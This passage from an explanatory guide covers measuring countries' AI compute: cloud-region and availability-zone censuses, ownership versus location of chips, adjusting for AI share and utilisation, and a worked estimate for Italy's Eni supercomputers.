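Counting cloud regions treats one with a hundred H100s the same as one with a hundred thousand. At the end of 2024, the EU had slightly more regions with AI chips than the United States. But the US clusters that Pilz and colleagues recorded in March 2025 had about 16 times the total performance of the EU clusters. Even if the researchers missed most European clusters, the omissions are very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

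The interviews were partly meant to fill this gap. None of the ten experts would or could give the number of chips in any region, but they agreed that a US region probably has more of a given chip than a foreign region that offers the same one. In some regions the supply is so small that only a few customers can use it at once, or that training a large model would take too long. A customer may therefore be unable to rent a chip that is on the price list.

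Dividing a company's chips equally among its regions would hide these differences. Suppose a cloud company has 2 million H100-equivalents in 40 regions, an average of 50,000 each. If five large US regions hold 60% of them, the other 35 average about 23,000. For a country with one typical smaller region, the simple average would be more than twice the real capacity. Estimating a region's capacity therefore requires finding its sites and estimating their size from power, permits or satellite images.

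A count of public cloud regions also leaves out private clusters, so the US total would not include xAI's Colossus. A company may also build a cluster for itself and rent it out once newer chips arrive, which would make the country's public cloud appear to grow without any new hardware.

Still, the method has advantages over most of the alternatives. Anyone can check the data, and each provider describes its chips the same way in every country, so a comparison between Chile and Thailand is fair in at least that respect. Unlike the Top500, the lists identify AI hardware directly. They also cover small countries where a search for large clusters finds nothing. A start-up or university that wants to rent compute nearby may find it more useful to know that a suitable chip is on offer than to know the national total.

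Governments could supply the missing figures. According to Lehdonvirta and colleagues, Norway has required data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and work.

### The OECD's move to availability zones

The OECD's automated queries now use a smaller unit than the cloud region. A region contains one or more availability zones, each of which may contain one or more data centres. The OECD covers seven providers: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Exoscale, Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba. It plans to add others, including Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, a US company that specialises in renting out AI chips.

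The update also replaces the division between training and inference with four tiers:

| Tier | Suitable for | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia A100, H100 and B300, Google TPU v7 |
| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | Nvidia V100 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference | Nvidia T4, Amazon Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | Nvidia P100 |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for a particular job, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch. Each zone belongs to the tier of its best chip, and zones without GPUs form a separate group.

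Including Google's and Amazon's own chips corrects a large omission in the 2023 census, which counted only Nvidia's. The tiers are still very broad. Nvidia's A100 and B300 are both in the top tier, although the B300 is about seven times as fast at 16 bits. The OECD's list also places Google's TPU v3 in both of the top two tiers, so it is unclear which tier a zone belongs in if that is its best chip. Huawei is not yet among the providers, so its Ascend chips don't appear, which makes the data a poor guide to how far China has moved to domestic hardware.

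One of the OECD's indicators is the share of a country's zones in each tier. This share shows how common advanced chips are among the zones, not how many of them the country has. A country with a single zone that offers a few A100s would score 100% for the top tier, while a country with 12 zones, three of them full of B300s, would score 25%. Counts of zones also aren't comparable with the older counts of regions, since one region may have several zones.

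### Location, owner and supplier

A chip on a country's territory may belong to a foreign company and come from a foreign supplier. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) therefore use the end-2024 census to answer three separate questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supplied the chips.

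The next table compares location with ownership. The ownership figures are from a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2025.

| Place | Regions with AI chips on its territory | Regions with AI chips that its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 | 87 |
| China | 22 | 39 |
| European Union (all of Europe for ownership) | 27 | 6 |
| Elsewhere | 57 | 0 |
| **Total** | **132** | **132** |

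The EU hosts the most cloud regions, but European companies own very few. American companies had 63 of their 87 regions outside the United States, and Chinese companies had 19 of their 39 outside China. US companies therefore ran 61 to 63 of the 84 regions outside both countries, or about three-quarters.

The rest of the world has a zero because the nine providers the researchers chose were all American, Chinese or European, so a Japanese or Indian cloud company could not appear. The same weakness affects the ITU report's statement that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI, because six of the nine providers were from those two countries. According to ITPro, the researchers acknowledge that smaller, local companies may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

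*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States, without a fixed list of providers, and found a similar pattern. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value. For projects described as having AI uses, the shares were 27% and 56%. The review found no operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Leaving those out raises the US share by value to 75%, close to the share of regions in the Oxford census. The real share is probably lower, because a project with an unidentified operator seems less likely to involve a well-known American company. The values also include planned projects, and using them to measure compute assumes that investment is proportional to compute.

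Chip supply is even more concentrated. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarises the Oxford research, reports that only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers and that US companies supply over 95% of the world's total. The sales estimates support this. Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 was about 3% of the 22 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and other Chinese suppliers added little.

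"Supplier" here means the company that designs and sells the chip. Counting by place of manufacture would give completely different results, because factories in Taiwan make most of these chips. In October 2023, Taiwan had only one public cloud region with AI chips, which offered nothing newer than the V100.

Projects with a national label often depend on foreign companies too. The CNAS index covers more than 170 "sovereign" AI projects, including infrastructure and models. More than three-fifths have a disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company, so about half of all the projects have a disclosed US partner.

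Each total is useful for a different decision. Location determines where the electricity comes from and gives the host government the most enforceable legal power over the site. Ownership matters because some laws apply to a company wherever its machines are. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* gives two examples: the US CLOUD Act, which can make American providers hand over data stored abroad, and China's National Intelligence Law, which requires Chinese companies to help with state intelligence work. A government worried about future chip deliveries or export controls needs the breakdown by supplier.

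If a country persuades an American cloud company to build a new region there, the country's total by location rises. The chips may be safer from a foreign government's decision to block remote access, but their owner and supplier are still American. The country must also supply the data centre with power, water and land.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI provides a better measure of ownership, which counts computing power and includes private clusters. It estimates that five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Out of a world stock of 22 million H100-equivalents, 71% would be nearly 16 million. The same companies provided only about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Their share of all compute is higher partly because Google and Amazon also design chips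 for their own data centres.

This 71% covers compute that five companies own anywhere in the world, whereas Epoch AI's estimate that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States covers chips on US soil, whoever owns them. The two figures are close by coincidence. Including other American owners, such as CoreWeave and xAI, would raise the US share by ownership above 71%, so the United States probably owns a larger share of the world's compute than it hosts.

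Epoch AI also warns that a chip's owner may not be its user. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they rely on. OpenAI mainly rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI assigns those chips to the cloud companies, so a list of owners can't show how much compute each developer has. A large owner also doesn't necessarily use its chips for its own models. Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers.

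Even "owner" can mean several things. The Oxford census counts the company that offers the cloud service as the owner, the review of 775 projects uses the operator, and Epoch AI uses the company that controls the chips. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from smaller cloud companies and rents them to its own customers. The census would count those chips as Microsoft's, while Epoch AI would assign them to the smaller company. Investors may also own part of a site through a joint venture, as they do with some of xAI's data centres. An estimator should apply one definition to every site, since mixing definitions could count the same chips under two owners.

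### When the user is in another country

Because people can use compute remotely, a fourth national total counts it by the country of the person or company using it. The examples below show which country the same chips would count toward in each total. The first is a real company, Qhala, which is building a language model for African languages and had no suitable compute nearby.

| Example | Location | Owner | Supplier | User |
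|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qhala, in Kenya, rents Nvidia chips in a US company's data centre outside Africa | Host country | United States | United States | Kenya |
| A German company rents Nvidia chips in a US cloud region in the Netherlands | Netherlands | United States | United States | Germany |
| A Chinese company rents Nvidia chips from a Malaysian company in Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia | United States | China |
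| A Thai company rents Nvidia chips in a Chinese cloud region in Singapore | Singapore | China | United States | Thailand |
| Core42, from Abu Dhabi, runs Nvidia chips in New York for an American customer | United States | United Arab Emirates | United States | United States |

The Qhala row assumes an American owner and supplier because the NZ Herald report names neither. Like the Singapore example, most of the 19 regions that Chinese companies ran abroad would count towards a third country by location, China by ownership and the United States by supplier, since all but three used Nvidia chips.

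Compute rented abroad often works less well than the same chips nearby. Qhala's staff do much of their work in the morning because data moves faster while most American programmers are asleep. Foreign laws and high prices can also cause problems, so a research ministry should list rented foreign compute on a separate line.

To estimate how much compute a country's residents use, start with what is there and adjust for trade in both directions:

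compute used by residents = compute in the country − compute rented to foreign customers + compute rented abroad

If a country has 30,000 H100-equivalents in use, foreign customers rent 18,000 of them, and its residents rent 9,000 abroad, then its residents use 21,000. The difference between the capacity located in a country and the capacity its residents use could be much larger in a small country with large data centres, such as Ireland.

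The calculation is simple, but the two rental figures are hard to get. A government could ask cloud companies to total their billing records by country, although a billing address can mislead if a multinational pays through a subsidiary. When someone in Brazil uses a chatbot, an American developer may be renting the chip that runs it, so the use could be assigned to either country. For a national estimate, it is usually more practical to assign it to the developer's country, because the developer signs the contract and decides what the chips do.

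Capacity from announced partnerships can also count towards different countries by location, ownership and use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom, Argentina, South Korea, India and Norway among the countries where OpenAI's Stargate infrastructure project has formed partnerships. A Stargate site in Norway would count towards Norway by location once its chips were running. The contract would determine the owner, and the share reserved for OpenAI would count as American use even though it ran on Norwegian electricity.

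## Adjust for facilities that AI shares with other work

A chip that can run AI may spend most of its time on something else. National supercomputers divide their computing time among climate, physics, chemistry and AI, often on the same GPUs. Commercial data centres also store files, host websites and stream video. The Italian energy company Eni uses its thousands of AI chips largely to turn seismic recordings into images of underground rock.

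Installed AI capacity counts all of these chips at peak speed. Estimating how much AI work a country gets from them requires two corrections, one for the time the chips spend on other jobs and one for how far below peak speed they run on AI jobs.

### The adjustment

AI work delivered (FLOP/s) = number of chips × peak speed × AI share × utilisation

The AI share is the fraction of the chips' time that goes to training or running AI models, and utilisation is again the fraction of peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a national research centre has 10,000 H100s, spends 30% of its time on AI, and reaches 40% utilisation at 16-bit precision:

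10,000 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.30 × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

That is 12% of the centre's peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or the work of about 1,200 H100s running AI at full speed all year.

The AI share must be a share of all hours in the period, including those when the chips were idle. Centres often report AI's share of used hours instead. If the 30% were a share of used hours and the chips sat idle 15% of the time, AI would have only 25.5% of all hours, and the result would fall to 1.0 × 10¹⁸. The utilisation figure should also come from AI jobs alone. A 64-bit simulation will always reach only a small fraction of a 16-bit peak, so an average over all jobs would be too low.

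The next table changes one term at a time, using ranges that an outsider might reasonably consider for a shared research machine.

| Term | Central value | Range | AI work delivered (10¹⁸ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 9,500–10,500 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Peak speed | 989 trillion FLOP/s | Fixed once the chip model is known | 1.2 |
| AI share | 30% | 15–60% | 0.6–2.4 |
| Utilisation | 40% | 30–50% | 0.9–1.5 |

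Most of the error comes from the AI share. If the errors are independent, all four terms together leave the answer uncertain by a factor of about 2.1 in either direction, barely more than the factor of 2 from the AI share alone. If the centre measured its AI share to within a tenth, the combined uncertainty would drop to a factor of about 1.3, mostly from utilisation. For a company's AI cluster, the AI share is close to 100%, so utilisation is the largest source of error.

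### Several meanings of utilisation

Published utilisation figures often measure something other than the fraction of peak speed. China's rack rate, for example, shows only how many cabinets are occupied.

*Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) studies Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. It defines GPU utilisation as the proportion of time in which the chip is running any program. By this measure, about 75% of jobs used their GPUs for half of their runtime or less. Because this is a share of jobs rather than hours, a few large, well-tuned jobs could still account for most of the machine's computing. The measure also ignores how heavily the chip is used, so a GPU that constantly runs a tiny program on a tenth of its circuits scores 100%.

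The US government's Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory defines utilisation differently in its model of electricity use. Its *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) assumes that AI servers average 80% utilisation for training and, by 2030, 20% for inference. It treats a server that is actively training as running at about 100%, even though its chips may be doing only 40% of the arithmetic they could do at peak. To use these figures in the formula, an estimator has to multiply them by the fraction of peak that the chips reach while active. If that fraction is 40%, training servers would deliver 32% of their peak over a year and inference servers 8%. The inference figure could be lower because memory speed often limits inference.

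The 20% for inference is uncertain. The laboratory's previous edition assumed 40%, which gives twice as much estimated inference work from the same chips. Industry experts then told the researchers that companies install enough inference servers for their busiest hours, which leaves many of them nearly idle the rest of the time. Smith and colleagues say there was "little-to-no measured data" to verify the earlier assumption, and that verifiable data on inference are still lacking.

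Adjusting only the public machines is unfair because companies' AI servers also deliver far less than their peak. Smith and colleagues assume that training will take roughly 20% of AI servers' power in 2030 and inference 80%, which gives a weighted average utilisation of 32%. If the chips reach 40% of peak while active, a company's AI servers deliver about 13% of their peak, almost the same as the 12% from the hypothetical research centre. Adjusting the research centre but leaving the company at peak speed would make the company look about eight times as productive per chip.

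### AI shares in commercial data centres

The OECD blueprint gave two estimates of how much computing went to AI, both from before or soon after ChatGPT's release. Machine learning consistently accounted for less than 15% of Google's total energy use from 2019 to 2021. An unnamed large cloud provider estimated that its business customers spent 7–10% of their computing budgets on AI, with 3–4.5% for training and 4–4.5% for inference. About 40% of that AI spending went to ordinary processors, so a count of AI chips would have missed a good part of the work.

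The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy supply and demand, has published more recent figures than these two estimates. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. Consumption by AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025 and will triple by 2030. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, adds that consumption by conventional data centres will rise by 40%.

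Together these figures imply an AI share. If AI-focused centres used *a* terawatt-hours in 2025, then:

3*a* + 1.4 × (485 − *a*) = 950

This gives about 169 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 35% of the total, rising to about 53% in 2030. Because the growth rates are rounded, it is safer to say "about a third" and "about half". The 50% growth implies about 113 terawatt-hours for 2024, or 27% of that year's total.

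The IEA's categories describe whole data centres, so electricity for websites hosted in an AI-focused building counts as AI use, while electricity for a few AI servers in a conventional building doesn't. Where the line between the two kinds of building is drawn can change the result a great deal. Xie and colleagues found that AI-oriented facilities used 57.2 terawatt-hours in 2024, about half of what the IEA's figures imply. Their survey relied on public records, which rarely show whether a data centre mainly provides AI, cloud computing, streaming or web hosting. The IEA's model relies heavily on server shipments, so it can include AI hardware at sites that nobody has identified.

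Smith and colleagues classify servers instead of buildings. They count a server as an AI server if it contains GPUs or custom AI chips, and they include some servers with only ordinary processors but extra memory and networking for AI. They do this regardless of what the server runs, so a GPU server running a weather model would count. The IEA makes a similar simplification in *Energy demand from AI*, which describes electricity use by servers with accelerators as "mainly driven by AI adoption".

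A single projection can give very different figures for AI's share, depending on what is measured. In Smith and colleagues' main scenario for the United States in 2030, AI servers are nearly 40% of all servers but use 84% of server electricity and 55% of all data-centre electricity. The 55% figure is lower than the 84% because data centres also use electricity for storage, networking and cooling.

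These percentages don't belong in the formula if the estimator started by counting AI chips. Suppose a 100-megawatt data centre uses a third of its electricity for AI hardware. It could hold about 64,000 H100s if it held nothing else, so a third of that, or 21,000, is a sensible estimate. But if delivery records already show 21,000 H100s at the site, multiplying by a third would wrongly reduce the count to 7,000, because the data centre's other work runs mostly on ordinary servers that were never in the chip count.

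Shares of electricity also differ from shares of computing because idle chips draw power. Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server uses 20% of its maximum power. A server that is active for 20% of the year and idle for the rest would therefore use at least 44% of its electricity while idle.

### AI shares on public supercomputers

Public supercomputers need the correction more, because simulations and AI jobs run on the same chips. The clearest published figure is for LUMI, the European machine in Finland. LUMI (2025) announced, when the June 2025 Top500 came out, that over half of its computing resources had gone to "AI-related research and innovation". The announcement did not define "AI-related".

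Other statements about LUMI sound similar but measure different things. CSC, the Finnish centre that operates the machine, reports that over half of about 3,500 projects incorporated AI, but this counts all projects equally, regardless of size. In a LUMI user survey, AI users outnumbered physicists for the first time. The survey covers only people who responded, and AI users could outnumber physicists while making up well under half of them.

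LUMI's figure is also probably a share of the hours that people used. Manninen's *Towards quantum-accelerated AI supercomputing with LUMI-AI* gives 19 December 2022 as the date when the machine's second phase opened to users. By June 2025, about 21,700 hours later, users had consumed 140 million GPU-hours. The machine's 11,900 GPUs could have provided about 258 million in that time. If LUMI counts one chip running for one hour as one GPU-hour, users took up only about 54% of the time available.

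Counting half of LUMI's 4,600 H100-equivalents as AI capacity gives 2,300. If the chips were in use 54% of the time and AI had half of those hours, the figure is about 1,240. The true number may be between the two. AI jobs rely on GPUs more than other work does, so AI's share of GPU time could be well above half. The low usage partly reflects stability problems in LUMI's early years, and its operators say nearly all the servers have since been available nearly all the time.

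Other European machines have less informative records. A presentation by EuroHPC, which includes LUMI, reports that 2,334 projects had received 145 million node-hours since December 2021 (EuroHPC JU, 2026). A node is a single server, and the total combines servers with four GPUs and servers with none. If AI projects used 30 million of 100 million node-hours, all on GPU servers, and other projects used only 20 million node-hours on GPU servers, AI would have 30% of the node-hours but 60% of the GPU time.

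EuroHPC labels some AI work by the route users apply through. One of its calls separates "AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects" from a route for other industrial users. Adding up the hours awarded through these routes would give a minimum for AI, because AI projects can also apply for general access. *Compute for Good* (Bas and Acelas, 2024) reports that EuroHPC had received 120 AI-related applications by September 2023, before it had a separate AI route. Of these, 30 were for its two largest kinds of general access.

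Official limits don't show the AI share either. Under the access policy of December 2023, the AI route could receive up to 20% of the time on machines with AI accelerators, and the two large general routes could receive up to 50% and 70%. These ceilings add up to 140%, and AI projects could use any of the three routes.

For some machines, analysts have to infer the AI share from the machine's purpose. Bas and Acelas list the United Kingdom's AI Research Resource, which includes Isambard-AI, as a facility for AI-oriented activities. It is reasonable to start by assuming a high AI share for Isambard-AI, but many of its users work on AI for science, where the boundary between AI and other work is unclear. The US Department of Energy usually awards time on its supercomputers by project and scientific field. A chemistry project that spends half its hours training a model may therefore appear only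 under chemistry.

| Source | Period | Reported or implied AI share | What counts as AI | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, on Google | 2019–21 | Under 15% | Machine learning work | The company's energy use |
| OECD, on a cloud provider | Before 2023 | 7–10% | AI and machine learning applications | Customers' spending on computing |
| IEA and Kauf | 2025 | About a third | Everything in AI-focused data centres | World data-centre electricity |
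| Smith and colleagues | 2030 (projection) | 55% | Servers with AI hardware | US data-centre electricity |
| LUMI | To June 2025 | Over half | "AI-related" research and innovation | Computing resources used |
| CSC | Undated | Over half | Projects incorporating AI | Number of projects |

LUMI's figure is the only one in the table close to what the formula needs. It shouldn't be applied to every public machine, because AI's share will be much lower at a centre that runs weather forecasts and much higher at one built for AI start-ups. For a shared machine with no published figure, a range such as 15–60% reflects the uncertainty better than a single number.

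### How a facility can measure its share

Allocation records are the easiest place to start. Researchers describe their project when they apply for computing time, and the centre records how many hours it awards. A centre could add a question to the application form about what fraction of the hours will go to training or running AI models. The answers would describe only planned use. Projects change direction, some use a fraction of their hours, and applicants may exaggerate their AI work when funding favours it.

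The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to servers, logs each job's project, servers, and start and end times. A job that runs for six hours on ten Polaris servers takes up 240 GPU-hours, because each server has four GPUs and the job gets all of them, even if it uses only one. If it is an AI job, all 240 count toward AI's share, since nobody else could use the idle GPUs. But the log may not show what the job was for, beyond a name that the user chose.

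The centre can fill in some of this by recording which program each job starts and which libraries it loads. Loading PyTorch suggests AI, and starting a well-known climate program suggests simulation. This method can overcount AI, because some scientists use PyTorch for ordinary arithmetic that they want to run quickly on GPUs. It can also undercount AI, because the centre may not see which libraries a job uses if the job is packed into a container (a bundle that holds a program and everything it needs).

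Counters inside chips record how much data the chips move and which circuits they use. Cankur, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data*, used such counters on Perlmutter, a supercomputer at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, to find out whether memory or arithmetic was limiting each job. The test compares how many operations a job does per byte it reads with how many the chip can do in the time it takes to read a byte. An H100, for example, can do about 989 trillion 16-bit operations and read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so a job that does fewer than about 295 operations per byte will leave some of the arithmetic circuits waiting for data.

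Memory limited 81% of jobs on Perlmutter. This is further evidence that peak speed overstates the work a shared machine does, but it doesn't show what share of that work was AI, because memory limits many simulations as well as a language model answering one user at a time. *Minos* (2026) sorts GPU programs by their power draw and how they use the chip, so it can also put an AI program and a simulation that behave alike in the same class. Heavy use of the 16-bit matrix units would be a better sign of AI, though emulated 64-bit arithmetic also uses low-precision units.

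Combining these records can narrow the range considerably. The table below shows a 30-day month at the invented centre with 10,000 H100s. Software detection classified most of the hours in the scheduler's log, and staff checked the largest unidentified jobs against their project descriptions.

| What the chips were doing | Million chip-hours | Share of all hours |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly AI | 1.80 | 25% |
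| Clearly other work | 3.60 | 50% |
| Mixed or unidentified | 0.72 | 10% |
| No job | 1.08 | 15% |
| **Total** | **7.20** | **100%** |

The AI share is 25–35%, depending on how much of the mixed work counts as AI, so the AI work delivered is 1.0 to 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A centre that excluded idle hours would report a share of 29–41% from the same logs.

Cloud companies would find this harder. They know which chips a customer rents and for how long, but contracts and encryption may prevent them from seeing the customer's programs. This matters little for most AI chips, because few customers would pay for an expensive one to host a website. A national survey could therefore ask cloud companies for rented and idle hours, and classify work in detail only on public machines.

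### Jobs that are hard to classify

Many scientific programs now contain a trained model. DeePMD uses deep learning to help simulate the movement of atoms. OpenFold predicts the shape of a protein by running a trained model as part of a longer procedure. *Minos* treats both as hybrids of machine learning and scientific computing.

A centre needs a rule for counting hybrid jobs, and the choice of rule can affect the result more than the quality of the centre's logs. Suppose a climate simulation uses 1,000 chip-hours, including 150 to run a trained model that represents clouds. Counting every job that contains AI gives 1,000 hours, counting only the time spent in the model gives 150, and classifying jobs by scientific field gives zero. CSC's count of projects "incorporating AI" resembles the broadest rule. Counting only the time spent in the model fits the definition of AI share best, but it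 requires measurements from inside the program. A centre that can't get them could ask its main users for an estimate or report hybrid jobs separately.

Some workflows alternate between AI and simulation on the same chips. *MOFA* (2025) describes a search for materials that capture carbon dioxide, which ran on up to 450 of Polaris's 560 servers. A generative model proposes molecular building blocks, and other tasks assemble them into structures and test the results by simulation. The workflow has seven kinds of task, some of which take a whole GPU while others share one. If a scheduler's log showed a 450-server run as a single job, the centre would have to put all 1,800 GPUs in one category. The workflow's own task records would be much more useful.

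Companies also use AI chips to rank advertisements and recommend videos. In the shipment data that Smith and colleagues used, about 27% of the accelerators shipped in 2024 were custom chips, mostly Google's TPUs and Meta's MTIA chips in nearly equal numbers. Meta designed its early MTIA chips mainly for ranking and recommendations. Ranking and recommendation systems are trained models, so their hours belong in the AI share. But the total would mislead a ministry that wants to know how many language models its companies could train. If a company has 50,000 H100-equivalents and uses 60% of their time for recommendations, its AI share may be 100%, but only the equivalent of 20,000 H100s is used for anything else.

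### The case for leaving capacity unadjusted

A machine's AI share reflects past use, and a government can change that share without buying more chips. EuroHPC's machines were built mainly for scientific research. In September 2023 the European Commission's president announced that they would open to AI start-ups, and by December EuroHPC had a new access policy with a route for AI. An estimate based on the AI share from early 2023 would have reflected use under the old policy. In a crisis, a government might move faster and give most of a national machine's capacity to one urgent project.

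Manninen, who directs the LUMI AI Factory, argues that one platform can serve both simulation and AI users. The presentation also shows that switching between them isn't automatic, because their needs differ. Simulations need higher precision, mostly write data to storage and sometimes use the full machine for a single job. AI users want storage that is fast to read, smaller portions of the machine, interactive access and private areas for their data. LUMI's planned successor, LUMI-AI, is meant to let staff use software to divide the same hardware between these uses. As more machines work this way, the share of computing that went to AI in the past becomes a weaker guide to how much AI work a country could do.

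Unadjusted figures are also better for comparing countries, because very few facilities publish an AI share, and those that do define it differently. Adjusting one country's total with a measured 30% and another's with a guess of 60% could reverse their order without good evidence. Peak speed is at least the same for a given chip in every country.

No government could turn all of its shared capacity over to AI. Weather forecasts have to continue. Finland can't reassign all of LUMI alone, because eleven countries invested in it. Bas and Acelas also doubt that any company would get enough EuroHPC time to train a leading model, because the programme's mission is to serve many users. A government would need private owners to agree to the use of their machines, or the legal power to make them.

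A government planning for emergencies could estimate its surge capacity by replacing the current AI share with the highest one it could realistically impose. If the invented centre had to keep 20% of its time for forecasts and other essential work, AI could have up to 80%. Reassigning the chips would not make the AI jobs more efficient, so utilisation would stay at 40%. The centre would then deliver 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of AI work, up from 1.2 × 10¹⁸ now but still only about a third of its installed peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁸.

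## Work through an estimate for Italy

Italy is a good example because two of the ten highest-ranked machines in the November 2026 Top500, HPC7 and HPC6, belong to the Italian energy group Eni. The list therefore covers Italy's known large machines well, but it leaves out cloud companies' data centres. The estimate below adds up the 16-bit performance, without sparsity, of AI chips running in Italy in December 2026, whoever owns them. A second total covers the AI work those chips deliver.

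### Italy's place on the Top500

Italy had 18 systems on the June 2026 list. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Supercomputers* reports that the country fell from fourth place to seventh by "installed computing power". The United States, Japan, Germany and China took the first four places, followed by France and then South Korea.

Italy probably did not fall, because the two rankings seem to use different measures. The new one seems to be by number of systems, since its first four countries are in the same order as in the system counts from *TOP500 June 2026*, and a ranking by performance would put China second. The old one seems to be by combined Linpack score. In the November 2025 figures given in *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026), Italy was already seventh by number of systems and was fourth by combined score. An AI model researched and wrote that blog post, and its human author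 did not check every figure, but the figures fit this explanation.

HPC7, HPC6 and Leonardo, a public machine in Bologna, have a combined Rmax of 1.291 exaFLOP/s. Seven smaller machines with known scores add 0.078 exaFLOP/s. The other eight must each have at least 2.66 petaFLOP/s, the minimum for the June list, and together could add as much as about 0.1 exaFLOP/s if two older Eni machines are still listed. Italy's total is therefore between 1.39 and 1.47 exaFLOP/s, or about 7.5% of the list's total.

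That probably makes Italy third, behind the United States and China. The same blog post puts Japan at 1.28 exaFLOP/s and Germany at 1.13 in November 2025, so Japan might still be slightly ahead of Italy. Germany's figure also suggests that the earlier estimate of its share, 8%, was too high. That estimate assumed that Germany's smaller machines were of average speed.

### Convert Eni's two machines

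KeyFacts Energy's *Eni Ranks as the World's Leading Company by Computing Power* (2026) reproduces Eni's announcement, which gives HPC7 "a capacity of over 861 PFlops/s" and sixth place on the Top500. The 861 petaFLOP/s is the theoretical peak, but the rank depends on the Linpack score of 571.5 petaFLOP/s. JPT, a petroleum engineers' journal, gives both figures. The conversion starts from the number of chips rather than either figure.

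Each MI300A chip counts as 252 cores, so HPC7's 3,461,472 cores correspond to exactly 13,736 chips. Each of HPC6's servers has 944 cores and four MI250X chips, so its 3,143,520 cores correspond to 3,330 servers and 13,320 chips. Egypt Oil & Gas' *Eni Unveils HPC6 Supercomputer, Ranking No. 5 in TOP500 List* says HPC6 has over 3,400 servers, or at least 13,600 chips. The two counts for HPC6 differ by about 2%, probably because the Linpack run left out a few servers.

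| | HPC7 | HPC6 |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2026 | 2024 |
| Linpack score (exaFLOP/s) | 0.572 | 0.478 |
| Power during the test (megawatts) | 8.7 | 8.5 |
| AI chips | 13,736 MI300A | 13,320 MI250X |
| 16-bit peak per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 981 | 383 |
| 16-bit peak of the machine (exaFLOP/s) | 13.5 | 5.1 |
| H100-equivalents | 13,600 | 5,200 |

HPC7 is 1.2 times as fast as HPC6 on Linpack and 2.6 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, while drawing almost the same power. Together they are equivalent to about 18,800 H100s.

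The chip speeds come from AMD and are easy to misuse in two ways. First, AMD also gives a 16-bit figure with sparsity for the MI300A, which would double HPC7's total to 27 exaFLOP/s. Second, the MI250X is no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so at 8-bit precision HPC6 falls to about 2,600 H100-equivalents and the two systems together fall to about 16,200. This matters when comparing them with Epoch AI's 8-bit totals.

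Benchmark results suggest that the peak figures exaggerate HPC7's lead over HPC6. HPC7 scored 4.3 exaFLOP/s on the mixed-precision test HPL-MxP, according to TOP500, which is 32% of its 16-bit peak. HPC6 has no score in the test's top ten, but Finland's LUMI, which has fewer of the same chips, scored 2.35 exaFLOP/s, about 53% of its peak. If HPC6 did as well per chip, it would score about 2.7 exaFLOP/s, and HPC7's score would be 1.6 times that. HPC7 is new, though, and Eni may still be tuning it.

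Eni calls itself the world's leading company by computing power, which may be true among companies that submit their machines to the Top500 but isn't true of companies in general. Microsoft had at least 475,000 H100s at the end of 2024 by the lowest public estimate, about 25 times Eni's total. Eni's HPC7 has about 1% of the AI capacity of xAI's Colossus 2.

### What Eni does with its chips

Eni bought its supercomputers mainly for simulation and imaging underground rock. Industry EMEA's *Eni launches new supercomputer HPC6* lists optimising industrial plants and making geological work more accurate among the uses of Eni's computing. For HPC7, Eni mentions simulating biofuels and plasma behaviour in fusion reactors. Some of this work may include trained models, but none of it is clearly AI.

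The AI share may be rising. In July 2026 Eni opened its supercomputers to outside companies, start-ups and research centres, partly to help them develop AI. Ripoli (2026), in *Eni rende disponibile la propria potenza di supercalcolo per accelerare l’innovazione*, writes that Eni already applies AI to its own industrial processes. Linkiesta's *Eni apre il proprio supercalcolo all’ecosistema italiano dell’innovazione* (2026) says that only part of the capacity is on offer.

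Eni has not said how large that part is or how many customers have taken it up. A central estimate of 15% of all hours for AI seems reasonable, with a range of 5% to 40%. The low end applies if AI is still a sideline. To reach the high end, Eni would have to rent out a large part of both machines for AI or move much of its own work to trained models. The high end is still below LUMI's reported share of over half, because LUMI has served AI researchers for years and Eni's machines are used full-time for industrial work.

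Eni is also planning an AI data centre campus with Khazna Data Centers, a company from the United Arab Emirates. The campus isn't running, so it counts as zero here.

### Leonardo

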